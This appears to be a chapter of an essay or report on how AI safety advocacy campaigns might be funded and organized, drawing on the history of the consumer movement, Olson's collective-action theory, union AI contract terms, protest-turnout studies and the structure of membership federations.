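The movement's largest remaining goal was a federal agency to represent consumers before other agencies and the courts. The agency proposed in the final version would have had no regulatory authority, according to the summary of an amendment vote on Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The House voted on versions of the proposal four times. The 1971 vote count comes from a statement by the bill's sponsor, Holifield (1973), in *Consumer Protection Agency*. The 1974 count comes from a White House memo, Needham's *Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975), and the 1978 count comes from the roll call, Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 747*.

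| House vote | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1971 | 344 | 44 | +300 |
| 1974 | 293 | 94 | +199 |
| November 1975 | 208 | 199 | +9 |
| February 8, 1978 | 189 | 227 | −38 |

The defeat surprised people because the bill seemed to have all the support it needed. A *Washington Post* article, which the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2022) reposted, listed endorsements from President Carter, the Speaker of the House and 150 consumer, labor, elderly and citizen groups. The public favored the bill by two to one in Harris surveys.

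Some early supporters probably risked little by voting yes. In 1971, representatives could expect somebody else to stop the bill, as the Senate did the following year. In *Nixon and Big Business Block Consumer Bills*, Nader blamed the White House and corporate lobbyists for that defeat. President Ford also opposed the agency. Carter had campaigned for it, so a yes vote in 1978 could create it.

Business had also caught up with the consumer movement in political organizing. In 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer who soon joined the Supreme Court, urged the US Chamber of Commerce to organize companies to fight politically. Chief executives founded the Business Roundtable the next year to lobby in person. Companies that Nader had surprised in 1966 now had Washington offices, money for campaigns and local managers who could write to their own representatives.

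After the vote, the National Association of Manufacturers told its members that "Business deserves all the credit," according to a 1978 column reposted under the name of Common Dreams (2023). Nader also attributed the defeat to business influence. In *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, he reported that House members and staff did not dispute the bill's merits but could not afford to lose business contributions. Both sides had a reason to emphasize business influence, since the manufacturers' lobbyists wanted to impress the companies that paid them, and Nader preferred to blame money rather than weak support.

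Opponents gave other reasons. Congressman Nick Rahall (1978), a West Virginia Democrat, asked why taxpayers should fund another bureaucracy to do what existing agencies ought to be doing. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, had warned of a "super agency" with the power to fund consumer activists. The fight was partly over patronage, because a consumer agency that gave grants could have supported the movement for decades.

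The demand was also harder to picture than a safer car. Voters could imagine a seat belt saving them in a crash, but few could say how a consumer lawyer at a hearing on freight rates would help them.

With a small staff and good press contacts, the consumer movement could discover a harm, prove who caused it and get a law through Congress while the public was angry and the industry unprepared. It could also sue agencies and watch how they enforced the law. It was much weaker when the issue was dull and the industry had time to prepare, because it had few members who could visit a representative at home, and two-to-one support in a national poll did not make up for their absence. The bill would have passed if twenty representatives had switched their votes, so the movement needed a few hundred committed people in each of perhaps thirty close districts.

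### Who pays for AI safety campaigns

AI safety campaigning in late 2026 had the same strengths and weaknesses, but more money. Much of it came from people connected with *effective altruism*, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about advanced AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, backs the movement's largest foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, has also funded some of the groups that AI's new critics are joining, according to the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*.

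The amounts below come from Axios's *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), an announcement by the Future of Life Institute (2026), and Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer, an AI news site, disclosed in the article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

| Who paid | For what | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
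| Anthropic | Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation | $20 million | Axios |
| All donors, including Anthropic | Public First Action | $80 million by June 2026, by its own count | Axios |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety, a research and policy nonprofit | Over $10.5 million from late 2022 to early 2024 | Transformer |
| Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit | Advertising in five states | Up to $8 million | Future of Life Institute |
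| Center for AI Safety | Humans First | A loan of undisclosed size | Transformer |

Public First Action is tied to political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money to influence elections. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the donors funding the safety side's election spending. One new committee, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending that October.

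The Pro-Human AI Coalition brings together more than 50 organizations on four continents. It lists the Future of Life Institute, Omidyar's organization and Project Liberty, founded by the businessman Frank McCourt, on its steering committee. Its home page doesn't list what each of them pays. The Future of Life Institute had earlier invited church leaders, union representatives and activists from both parties to New Orleans, according to an article on the website of the Institute for Family Studies. The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Parents RISE! and the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which Nader founded with some of that first wave of consumer money.

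Local groups have much less. PauseAI, which wants to halt AI development and gets some of its funding from effective altruists, had 30 active city groups in 2026, up from five the year before. The one in Boise, Idaho, had 10 volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition, the Miami Herald reported. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026), Vael Gates called grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates argued that scarcity makes organizers timid, and that they need money within weeks because little time is left to slow AI down.

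Gates used to run one such group, Humans in Control, and most of the groups described in the post wrote their own entries. But the comparison with research is plausible. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to one research nonprofit, Redwood Research, more than four times the cost of the Future of Life Institute's whole advertising campaign. Professional lobbying groups have also struggled to raise money. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for safety laws, and its director, Green-Lowe, warned that it would close within 30 days because its usual donors had declined to keep funding it.

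More money may be coming. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public, and Anthropic has since done so. Only a small part of that money would go to safety campaigns, and it would tie them to the fortunes of the companies they want to regulate. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Austin Chen suspected that Moskovitz and another major safety donor were already heavily exposed to AI investments. A crash in AI shares would shrink their giving, and a strict safety law could reduce the value of what they own. A campaign for such a law should recognize that it is asking donors to accept that loss, though they may well be willing to.

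### Is a donor-funded group a real constituency?

Critics call some of these groups *astroturf*, meaning campaigns that rich sponsors present as grassroots movements. Humans First has been accused of this most often. Staff at the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in January 2026, and it held its first public events in March, with separate coalitions for the left and the right. During a meeting in a New York church, David Sacks, then a leading White House adviser on AI, called it "a censorship power play," according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. A month later, Humans First became a conservative organization under Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who had helped organize the rally before the January 6 riot.

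The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* presented Humans First as an effective altruist project in disguise. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer answered that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, and that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years. But Kremer later told Transformer that Humans First had not repaid the center's loan, and declined to say how large it was.

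The critics are right that a donor-funded nonprofit created Humans First, lent it money and looked for people to lead it. It became a conservative group without a vote by members, and Joe Allen, a writer who had helped start it, left over the change.

Their suggestion that the public anger is fake has less support. At a New Jersey protest that Humans First had co-hosted, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people standing in heavy rain and wildfire smoke to oppose a data center. None of those interviewed seemed to know much about Humans First, and the local organizer learned that day who Kremer was. The protesters' anger was plainly their own, but Humans First can't claim them as supporters of testing frontier models, because they had come about a building in their town.

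There is a similar gap within the wider coalition. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders on the same side, but the newspaper noted that these allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. The Trump administration has blamed effective altruism for AI "doom" in general. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, critics told Forlini (2026) that this was a distraction from growing public concern.

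Walker's survey is the best general reply to the astroturf charge. Nearly nine in ten American citizen groups in 1980 had received outside start-up money, so taking such money is too common to mark a group as fake. Business associations have patrons too. In the 1940s, about 5 percent of the National Association of Manufacturers' members supplied roughly half its money.

This answers the charge only while a group is new. A donor can reasonably pay for the first two years of a parents' campaign, but if the parents still have no say in it after five years, the critics have a point. The consumer agency's defeat suggests that legislators will notice the difference anyway, because a group without members can do little to hurt their chances at the next election.

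### When an AI company pays

The clearest case of hidden money in AI campaigning involves OpenAI. In 2025 the company and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, were preparing rival California ballot measures on chatbots and children. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill, which Common Sense Media sponsored and the governor vetoed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In January 2026 the two merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would require age checks and parental controls, ban advertising aimed at children, and be the strongest such effort in the country.

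A new group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, then asked child-safety organizations for support. The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI's lawyers had formed the group and that OpenAI had funded it entirely and pledged $10 million. According to a summary of that report by Mysterium VPN, a software company, the outreach emails described the effort as sponsored by Common Sense and named OpenAI only in the small print of an attached flyer. Two of the 14 listed members resigned when they found out about OpenAI's involvement, and a third learned of it from the newspaper. Gizmodo and Futurism also covered the story, but both relied on the Standard, so they add little independent evidence.

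A public record supports the central point. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California campaign-finance form, gives the committee's name as the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, "sponsored by OpenAI." So the company had disclosed its role to the state, but the people it wanted as allies could easily miss the disclosure.

The measure's content also raised suspicion. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, joined other advocates in asking OpenAI to withdraw it. EPIC (2026) argued that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At the time, at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT. Common Sense Media could fairly reply that the previous bill had been vetoed and that a compromise with the industry might pass. That is a reasonable argument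 for a deal, but a coalition that speaks in parents' name should explain it to them before they sign.

Groups can accept company money openly. The Family Online Safety Institute publicly announced OpenAI as a member, and Anthropic's $20 million for Public First Action is also public. Disclosure lets people allow for the conflict of interest when they judge a group's advice, but doesn't remove it, since a company may favor rules that it already meets and its rivals don't. Patient groups that take money from drug companies face the same problem.

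### Choosing a funder

A new campaign can usually expect its first large check, realistically, only from a wealthy individual or a foundation. Foundations are slower and more cautious than individuals, and their grants come with the limits on lobbying and elections that gun control groups ran into. A campaign that expects to lobby a lot may need a second organization, a 501(c)(4), which can lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction.

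Small donors give a group the most freedom, and their names show politicians that people care about the issue, but finding them is slow. A group that spends $2 million a year and gets 80 percent of it from one foundation would need 64,000 members paying $25 a year to replace that money. Relying on small gifts can also tempt a group to send increasingly alarming appeals, because calm ones raise less.

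Unions have solved the free-rider problem among their own members, so they can offer dues money, meeting halls and people who vote. They are natural allies on wages, the use of workers' likenesses and surveillance at work. They have less reason to spend members' money on the risk that a future model escapes human control. An alliance can end when the partners' goals diverge, as it did when the auto workers broke with the students.

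A frontier developer can give more money than any of these funders, can give it faster, and knows more about the technology. But a group that speaks for people AI has harmed would probably lose too much trust by taking a developer's money, whatever the amount. A policy group that openly works with companies would lose less trust.

The best plan for most AI campaigns seems to be to start with a foundation's money and gradually replace it with money from members. A grant could pay for organizers in 20 districts in the first year, on condition that local members cover a growing share of the cost later. The consumer movement lacked this kind of local organization in 1978. Donors who expect dangerous AI very soon may object that this plan takes too long, and for a single urgent vote they may be right to pay for advertisements instead.

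Some signs suggest that a group answers to its funder:

- The funder's name is missing from the website and the emails, even if a state filing contains it.
- Demands stop where the funder's costs begin, as critics said of the limits on lawsuits in the California measure.
- The group has never publicly opposed the funder on anything that mattered. Public First Action could pass this test by backing a rule that Anthropic dislikes.
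- One source pays most of the budget and nobody has a plan to replace it.
- Members can't remove the director or change the program.

A group's agreement with its funder is weak evidence that the funder pressured it, because patrons tend to choose groups that already share their views. In Walker's survey, 46 percent of the groups that received government money wanted more government intervention in society, compared with 21 percent of those that received none, but patrons' choices could produce that gap without any pressure. Dropping a demand soon after receiving a grant is stronger evidence of pressure.

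## Giving each person a reason to join

A campaign that wants to replace a foundation's grant with dues has to get people to pay for a law that will protect them whether they pay or not. Olson thought large groups can do this only by also offering something else, because an organization that only lobbies has nothing to withhold from people who don't pay. In his *by-product theory*, a large group funds its lobbying with the surplus from a service people buy, or a membership they need, for reasons unrelated to the lobbying.

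American doctors had strong private reasons to belong to the American Medical Association (AMA) and its local societies. The societies helped members fight malpractice suits, and colleagues would testify for them. One doctor who founded a cooperative hospital lost his membership, and with it his expert witnesses and his malpractice insurance. The AMA also published a medical journal, which 89 percent of doctors in a Michigan survey received. Fewer than 30 percent read any other medical literature apart from their state society's journal. Olson suspected that professors would have been as powerful as doctors if their political association had also controlled the scholarly journals and conferences.

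The American Farm Bureau Federation is better evidence for the theory, because its membership rose and fell with the services members received. From 1914 the federal government helped pay for county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states funded an agent only in counties where farmers had formed an association, and members of these "farm bureaus" got the agent's help first. The federation had 466,000 members by 1921. Officials then restricted what agents could do for the bureaus, and membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, even though the federation was winning laws that farmers liked.

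Farm incomes also collapsed in those years, so the federation would have lost members anyway. But the Illinois bureau grew through the slump. It set up insurance companies and cooperatives that reserved some or all of their benefits for members. In 1925 it had a tenth fewer members than the Iowa bureau, and by 1933 it had twice as many. Other states copied the Illinois system, and national membership reached 1,275,000 in 1947.

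American unions similarly gained political power after they had become stable. Olson argued that they became stable only after they put bargaining with employers ahead of politics, since employers could require workers to join.

### A magazine and an insurance policy

Consumers and retired people have both supported large organizations by buying what they sold, even though both groups seem much harder to organize than doctors. Consumers Union, founded in 1936, tested products and published the results in the magazine now called *Consumer Reports*. People subscribed for help choosing products such as washing machines, and their money paid for the laboratories and for campaigns. In 1970 the organization helped Ralph Nader set up the Center for Auto Safety.

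AARP, the American lobby for older people, began with insurance. Ethel Percy Andrus, a retired school principal, spent years looking for a company that would cover retired teachers at a time when few insurers wanted customers over 65. She found one, and in 1958 she founded AARP to extend the idea to older people in general. AARP now has about 38 million members, and it earns much more from companies that sell insurance and other products under its name than from dues.

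This way of raising money weakens members' control. Olson pointed out that people who join for a service have a reason to stay even when they dislike the group's politics. In 2003 AARP endorsed a Medicare drug law that many of its members opposed. Tens of thousands quit, but they were a small fraction of AARP's roughly 35 million members. Critics also asked whether an organization that earned money from health insurance could give disinterested advice about it.

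### Three kinds of incentive

Olson wrote mainly about services and coercion. In a 1961 article, Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson divided the rewards that organizations offer into three kinds. *Material* incentives, such as a wage or an insurance discount, have a monetary value. *Solidary* incentives, which include friendship, status and fun, come from being with other people. *Purposive* incentives are the satisfaction of serving a cause.

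Most groups offer a mix of reasons to join. Veterans' organizations lobby for benefits that every veteran receives, but Olson noted that their local posts also run bars and dance halls for members and guests. GASP grew out of a circle of friends as well as a cause. The National Rifle Association offers members a magazine and training along with its cause.

The mix of reasons people have for joining a group affects how it behaves. A group that people join for insurance can change its demands without losing many members. A group that people join for a cause is easy to start because it needs no product, but its members may treat any compromise as a betrayal. PauseAI mostly offers a cause and the company of other members, so it will tend to attract people who are already worried about AI.

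### How many members would pay for a lobby?

Suppose a parents' association charges $40 a year for reviews of children's chatbots and a telephone helpline. Serving each member costs $30. If d is the dues, s is the cost of the service and L is the yearly lobbying budget, the number of members it needs is

N = L / (d − s)

Raising $5 million, the cost of the hypothetical campaign for the chatbot rule, would therefore take 500,000 members. That is 5 percent of the ten million parents in the example, so the association could fund the campaign even if the other 95 percent free ride. If it needed another $2 million a year for rent and management, it would need 700,000 members.

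Each parent will join only if the service is worth at least $40 to them, and a competitor without lobbyists could sell the same service for $31. If the association cut its price to $35, its surplus would halve and it would need a million members to cover the lobbying alone. Olson recognized this problem in a footnote. To keep a surplus, an organization needs an advantage its rivals lack, such as some monopoly power, favorable taxes or a good name.

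A cause can supply part of that advantage. A parent who gets $5 of satisfaction from supporting the campaign will pay $40 for a service worth $35. For most AI groups, combining a service with a cause looks more realistic than relying on either alone.

### What could an AI group offer its members?

The judgments below concern five possible benefits in the United States, and whether a group could keep each of them from non-members.

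| Benefit | Can a group withhold it from non-members? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI terms in a union contract | Mostly not, within a workplace | A union must represent everyone in the unit it bargains for, and about half the states let workers refuse to pay |
| Protection of voice and likeness | A law covers everyone, but a group can limit monitoring and takedown help to members | Most people don't expect to need it |
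| Legal help | Advice, yes; a court precedent, no | Lawyers will take the strongest cases without dues |
| Retraining | Yes | Colleges and employers offer it too |
| Support for parents after an incident | Yes, in principle | A group can hardly refuse a family in crisis |

Lawsuits can quickly turn a private benefit into one that non-members share. For example, authors' eligibility for the Anthropic settlement depended on their books, not on membership in a writers' organization.

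Few parents will pay in advance for legal help or incident support if they can join on the day something goes wrong, a problem insurers also face. The AMA could threaten to leave a doctor without a defense, but a children's charity that threatened to leave a grieving family without help would deserve to lose its reputation. It would do better to give emergency help to everyone and reserve product reviews, school workshops and routine advice for members. The group would then have less to sell, so it would probably still need donors.

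Performers know their income depends on their voice and likeness, so services covering these look more promising for them. Unions and professional bodies are the natural sellers, since they already collect dues and know who their members are.

No organization can offer its members private protection from a catastrophe that would kill everyone. People who fear one could still work through organizations that exist for other reasons, such as the unions that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Teachers and actors joined those unions for pay and contracts, so the endorsements are weak evidence of what members think about advanced AI. But the unions can reach millions of workers, which no new AI group could quickly do.

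### What writers and performers have won

Hollywood's unions have gone furthest in turning worries about AI into contract terms. Writers won their first AI rules in 2023 after a 148-day strike, Rutgers reported. According to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, studios promised to disclose any AI-generated material they give writers and not to force writers to use AI tools. Performers won rules on consent and payment the same year.

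The 2026 contracts kept or extended these protections. They include new rules on licensing writers' work, according to Screen Daily. For performers, the main change concerns "synthetic performers," which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* defines as performers made entirely with generative AI and not copied from a particular person. A producer must meet a test before using one, RedShark News reported.

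| | Writers | Performers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Studios must disclose AI material they give to writers and can't make writers use AI | Consent and payment for digital replicas |
| 2026 | Studios must notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train generative AI; the union can ask to discuss payment | Producers must show "significant additional value" before using a synthetic performer in place of an actor or the actor's existing digital replica; the contract includes an arbitration clause |

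The writers' new term gives the Writers Guild of America only the right to hear about a license and ask for a discussion, not to block the license or be paid. The performers' test may prove stronger. SAG-AFTRA's leaders expect it to limit synthetic performers to rare cases, though that depends largely on what arbitrators accept as "significant."

The writers' contract runs until May 1, 2030, according to the WGA. Both it and the performers' contract last four years, so the two unions have fixed their main AI terms for that period even though the industry is changing fast.

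Members approved both deals by wide margins. WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) gives the writers' vote as 4,282 to 456, and Screen Daily reported 91.4 percent support among the performers who voted. Both deals covered pay, health funds and pensions as well as AI. Bargaining over AI is a by-product of this broader work, because members who care little about AI still pay for the staff who negotiate over it.

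The approach has spread beyond film and television to advertising, where SAG-AFTRA members approved contracts in 2025 with rules on informed consent and payment for AI use. All these terms protect people's work and income, but none requires anyone to test whether a model is dangerous. A union that wanted such tests would have to ask legislators or AI companies for them, since film studios don't build frontier models.

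### Do people stay home when they expect a crowd?

Some people march, write letters or give money without getting any service in return. Olson thought that people hardly bother to work out whether an action is worthwhile when it takes little money or effort. He quoted Samuel Johnson, who said that most English people would vote to bring back the exiled Stuart kings but would not give twenty shillings for it. This helps explain why many more people sign petitions than become members.

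Joining a protest takes an afternoon and may carry some risk. If people treat the protest as a collective good, those who expect a large crowd should be more willing to stay home. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested this with 1,234 university students in Hong Kong before the annual pro-democracy march on July 1, 2016.

A week before the march, the students said whether they planned to go and guessed how many others in the study did. About 17 percent planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers gave that figure to a random two-thirds of the students and withheld it from the rest. Two weeks afterward, they asked who had gone. The percentages in the study work out to these numbers:

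| Student's original guess | Marched without seeing the figure | Marched after seeing the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Turnout fell by 2.1 percentage points among students who learned that more people planned to march than they had guessed, and rose by 6.4 points among those who learned that fewer planned to. Both results fit Olson's theory, but only 37 students in the whole study marched, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

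Free riding is only one possible explanation. Students also thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown, and some may have wanted to show their commitment, which is easier in a small crowd. Cantoni and colleagues expected the pattern mainly in long-running movements under governments that allow some protest. In a single uprising against a dictator, a bigger crowd may make each person safer and bring more people out.

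A larger German study, *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021), found the same pattern. It followed 1,510 adults in four cities around the climate strike of September 20, 2019. When people's estimate of others' turnout rose by 1 percentage point, their own chance of taking part fell by 0.67 points on average. Before the strike, they guessed on average that 25 percent of the group would go, but only 11 percent joined the protest in their city. Correcting that overestimate might have led more of them to join.

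But expecting a large crowd can also encourage people to join. In an experiment around rival German protests in 2018 and 2019, left-wing supporters became more willing to march when they read a high turnout forecast for their own side, while right-wing supporters became less willing. The left-wing supporters had closer ties to their movement and enjoyed its protests more, so they may have expected a bigger crowd to make the march more enjoyable.

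Friends also affect whether people keep participating. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) gave some Hong Kong students an incentive to attend one protest. This made them more likely to attend later protests, but only if enough of their social network had also received the incentive.

Large crowds can also encourage people who aren't considering joining. In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) found that news of high turnout made people think the movement was more capable of succeeding, but didn't change their environmental attitudes or how they planned to vote.

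The safest approach for an AI safety campaign is probably to recruit friends together and tell them why they are needed. Telling parents "We need eight more parents at Tuesday's hearing" gives each of them more reason to come than promising that thousands will be there. The campaign can publicize the size of the crowd afterward.

### When AI does the recruiting

AI has made one-to-one persuasion much cheaper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants chatted by text with the AI or a canvasser, or had an unrelated conversation, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

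The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the unrelated conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers might do better in person, since typing to paid survey participants is very different from their usual work. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

If the parents' association spends $30 to recruit a member, the $10 annual surplus from that member takes three years to cover the cost. If AI cut the cost to $3, the association would recover it in under four months. But the follow-up result suggests that a persuasive chat won't get members to pay next year's dues, so the association would still need a useful service or a friendly local chapter.

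Cheaper recruitment will probably help campaigners more than companies at first, because campaigners need large numbers of people, while a company can lobby with a few staff. But AI companies could use the same recruiting tools to turn satisfied users into the mass membership they have lacked. They also have more money to spend on recruiting, and they can already reach hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots.

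A campaign that recruits through a frontier developer's model depends on that developer. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could influence political contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A developer could refuse to let its model recruit for a law it opposes.

The campaign would also have to check what its AI recruiter tells people. In the study's earlier experiments on political opinions, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were largely unable to tell them apart. A safety group caught spreading an AI's false claims would suffer more than most organizations. The group should also tell people that they are talking to an AI. Doing so may lose it few recruits, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

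## Choosing a structure: federation, professional staff or coalition

The founders of a parents' campaign have to decide who will do its work and who will control it. One option is a *federation*, in which local chapters belong to state or regional bodies and a national one, and members choose the leaders. Another is a professional staff that raises money from donors and reaches supporters by email, with no chapters. The founders could also form a coalition of existing organizations, such as churches, unions and school associations.

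These judgments are for a new campaign in the United States:

| | Federation | Staff-led group | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per volunteer, but somebody has to recruit, train and visit chapters | High: salaries, rent, fundraising | Low, because partners lend their own staff |
| Speed | Usually years | Months | Weeks for one event, much longer for a detailed bill |
| Reach into legislative districts | Strong wherever a chapter is active | Weak, since supporters rarely know each other | As good as the partners' own branches |
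| Control over the message | Hard, since chapters speak for themselves | Easy | Limited to what every partner will accept |
| Survival after the founding crisis | Good if chapters have something else to do | Good while donors keep paying | Poor unless partners keep needing each other |

A campaign that faces a vote next month can't use chapters it hasn't built, as supporters of the consumer agency found in 1978.

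### National organizers usually came first

Most of America's largest old voluntary associations were founded as national projects, not by joining existing local groups, according to Skocpol, Ganz and Munson's *A Nation of Organizers* (2000). They studied 46 associations, excluding churches and political parties, that had enrolled at least 1 percent of American adults before the 1940s (or 1 percent of men or women, for single-sex groups). The founders of 28 of them (61 percent) set out to build a national organization. Nine associations began with a single city or state in mind, and three began as local outposts of foreign groups. Only six (13 percent) were combinations of existing groups. One of these was the General Federation of Women's Clubs, which a New York club started in 1890 by inviting about 60 other clubs to a meeting.

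A national office could start distant chapters because its members kept moving. David Royal joined the Knights of Pythias, a fraternal order, in Delaware in 1868 and moved to Minneapolis the next spring to build railway cars. He promoted the order in the workshop, collected 13 names and wrote to its national leader, who sent application forms and instructions. The leader later put Royal in touch with another member who had just arrived in the city, then came in July 1870 to help them open a lodge.

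State bodies also appeared early. Of 30 federations that Skocpol and colleagues could date, 11 had organized in at least 60 percent of the states before they enrolled 1 percent of adults, and about half reached both marks at around the same time. The researchers think state officers did most of the recruiting and needed a title, some credit and a share of the dues to make the travel worthwhile.

Thirty-four of the 46 associations had local, state and national levels, like American government. Groups that lobbied used this structure because state legislatures and Congress both made laws they cared about. In 1881 the head of the Good Templars, who campaigned against alcohol, pointed out that the liquor trade had local, state and national organizations. The Templars therefore had lodges to work on local opinion, a state body to oppose the state liquor union, and a national body to oppose the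 brewers and distillers.

Social clubs also organized as federations, which lobbying can't explain. The Odd Fellows met for ritual and mutual aid, yet their constitution borrowed phrases from the US Constitution. Skocpol and colleagues argue that founders facing an unfamiliar task copied a model everybody already understood and respected. A parents' campaign today has a practical reason to federate, because both Congress and the states are writing AI rules. But the form is probably less familiar now, since few young parents have belonged to a federation.

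Two early temperance groups failed for opposite reasons. The American Temperance Society was too top-down to keep its popular following and turned into a publishing and lobbying office. The Washingtonians of the 1840s were loosely connected local groups with few rules and no state or national body, and they could not outlast the first excitement. Many of their supporters moved to the Sons of Temperance and the Good Templars, which combined the cause with regular meetings and elected officers.

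### Did chapters outlast independent groups?

Skocpol and colleagues also traced local groups through the directories of eight small cities from about 1890, 1900, 1910 and 1920. They counted a group as stable if it appeared in at least three directories in a row or in the last two.

| Type of local group | Stable groups, average of eight cities |
|---|---|
| Religious congregations | 79% |
| Chapters of the largest federations | 60% |
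| Chapters of smaller federations | 30% |
| Unions | 24% |
| Groups outside any federation | 19% |

The 60 percent figure makes federations look slightly better than they are. The researchers chose the largest ones by the size they eventually reached, and a federation whose chapters kept closing would never have grown so large. Chapters of smaller federations, which are a fairer test, did better than independent groups in six of the eight cities, but the average difference was small.

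Belonging to a federation probably helps a chapter mainly when the federation has officers and money to spare. The Fraternal Order of Eagles asked strong chapters to look after weak ones. National and state leaders of other federations waived part of their chapters' dues in hard times, or raised money when a meeting hall burned down. An AI group with two paid organizers and 30 chapters can't do much of this.

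Building a federation can also take a long time. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded in 1874, had branches in 60 percent of states and territories by the early 1880s but didn't enroll 1 percent of American women until the late 1910s. All 46 associations grew very large, so we can't tell from them how many founders with national ambitions failed.

### Why staff replaced chapters

In a 2004 essay for The American Prospect, Skocpol described how professionals took over much of this work from the 1960s onward. Frances Willard had built the temperance union by traveling the country and recruiting organizers. When Marian Wright Edelman started the Children's Defense Fund, she got foundation grants and hired researchers and lobbyists. John Gardner launched Common Cause with a few large gifts, which paid for a mailing list.

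These founders had good reasons. The federal government was regulating more of life, so a group gained more from lawyers and lobbyists who could deal with agencies and congressional aides. Computers made mass mailing cheap. Many educated young people did not want to join associations that had kept out Black people or separated men from women. Women also had less time to run chapters as more of them took paid jobs.

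Skocpol thought the change deprived ordinary people of a way into politics. She and her colleagues estimated that in 1955, 3 to 5 percent of American adults served as officers or committee members in the 20 largest federations alone. A person could join to socialize and end up learning how to run a meeting or talk to a legislator. People who send checks to an advocacy group have to care about the issue already, and they tend to be well educated and well off.

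Chapters also gave national lobbyists a wider reach than most offices have. The American Legion, a conservative veterans' federation, helped to write and pass the GI Bill of 1944, whose benefits included funding for veterans' education. The Legion had posts all over the country, so it could press both liberal and conservative members of Congress.

But staff-led groups can win. Skocpol cites the political scientist Jeffrey Berry, who found that professional citizen groups increasingly beat business in legislative fights, especially on issues such as the environment. They made most of their gains on causes that middle-class supporters cared about. A staff-led AI group could similarly hear much more from worried software engineers than from call-center workers or data workers abroad.

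### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

The best modern evidence for chapters is the campaign against drunk driving. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in 1980, after a driver with previous drunk-driving convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter, Cari. By the mid-1980s MADD had more than 300 chapters, many led by bereaved parents. Volunteers supported victims' families, sat in courtrooms to watch how judges sentenced drunk drivers, and lobbied state legislators. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied.

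Doris Aiken started Remove Intoxicated Drivers (RID) in New York in 1978, before MADD was founded. Both organizations spread through local groups. RID mostly left its groups to run themselves, while MADD had a professional national office that raised money by mail and telephone. MADD grew much larger, though a 1983 television film about Lightner must have helped too.

In a 1996 article, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson used a mid-1980s survey of local groups to study why some attracted more members, volunteer labor and money than others. They found that leaders' effort mattered a great deal. Groups whose leaders put in more work tended to bring in more resources. A group's activities and the way it organized itself also made a difference. Some of the effect of effort could run the other way, since a busy group may give its leaders more to do. Still, the finding suggests that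 a national office should spend its money on freeing up good local leaders' time, for example by handling their bookkeeping or paying for child care.

MADD's chapters always had work between legislative votes, because there were new victims to help and trials to attend. This steady work probably helped the organization survive Lightner's departure in 1985, after a dispute with its board. A parents' AI group could similarly keep busy by running school workshops and helping families report harmful chats.

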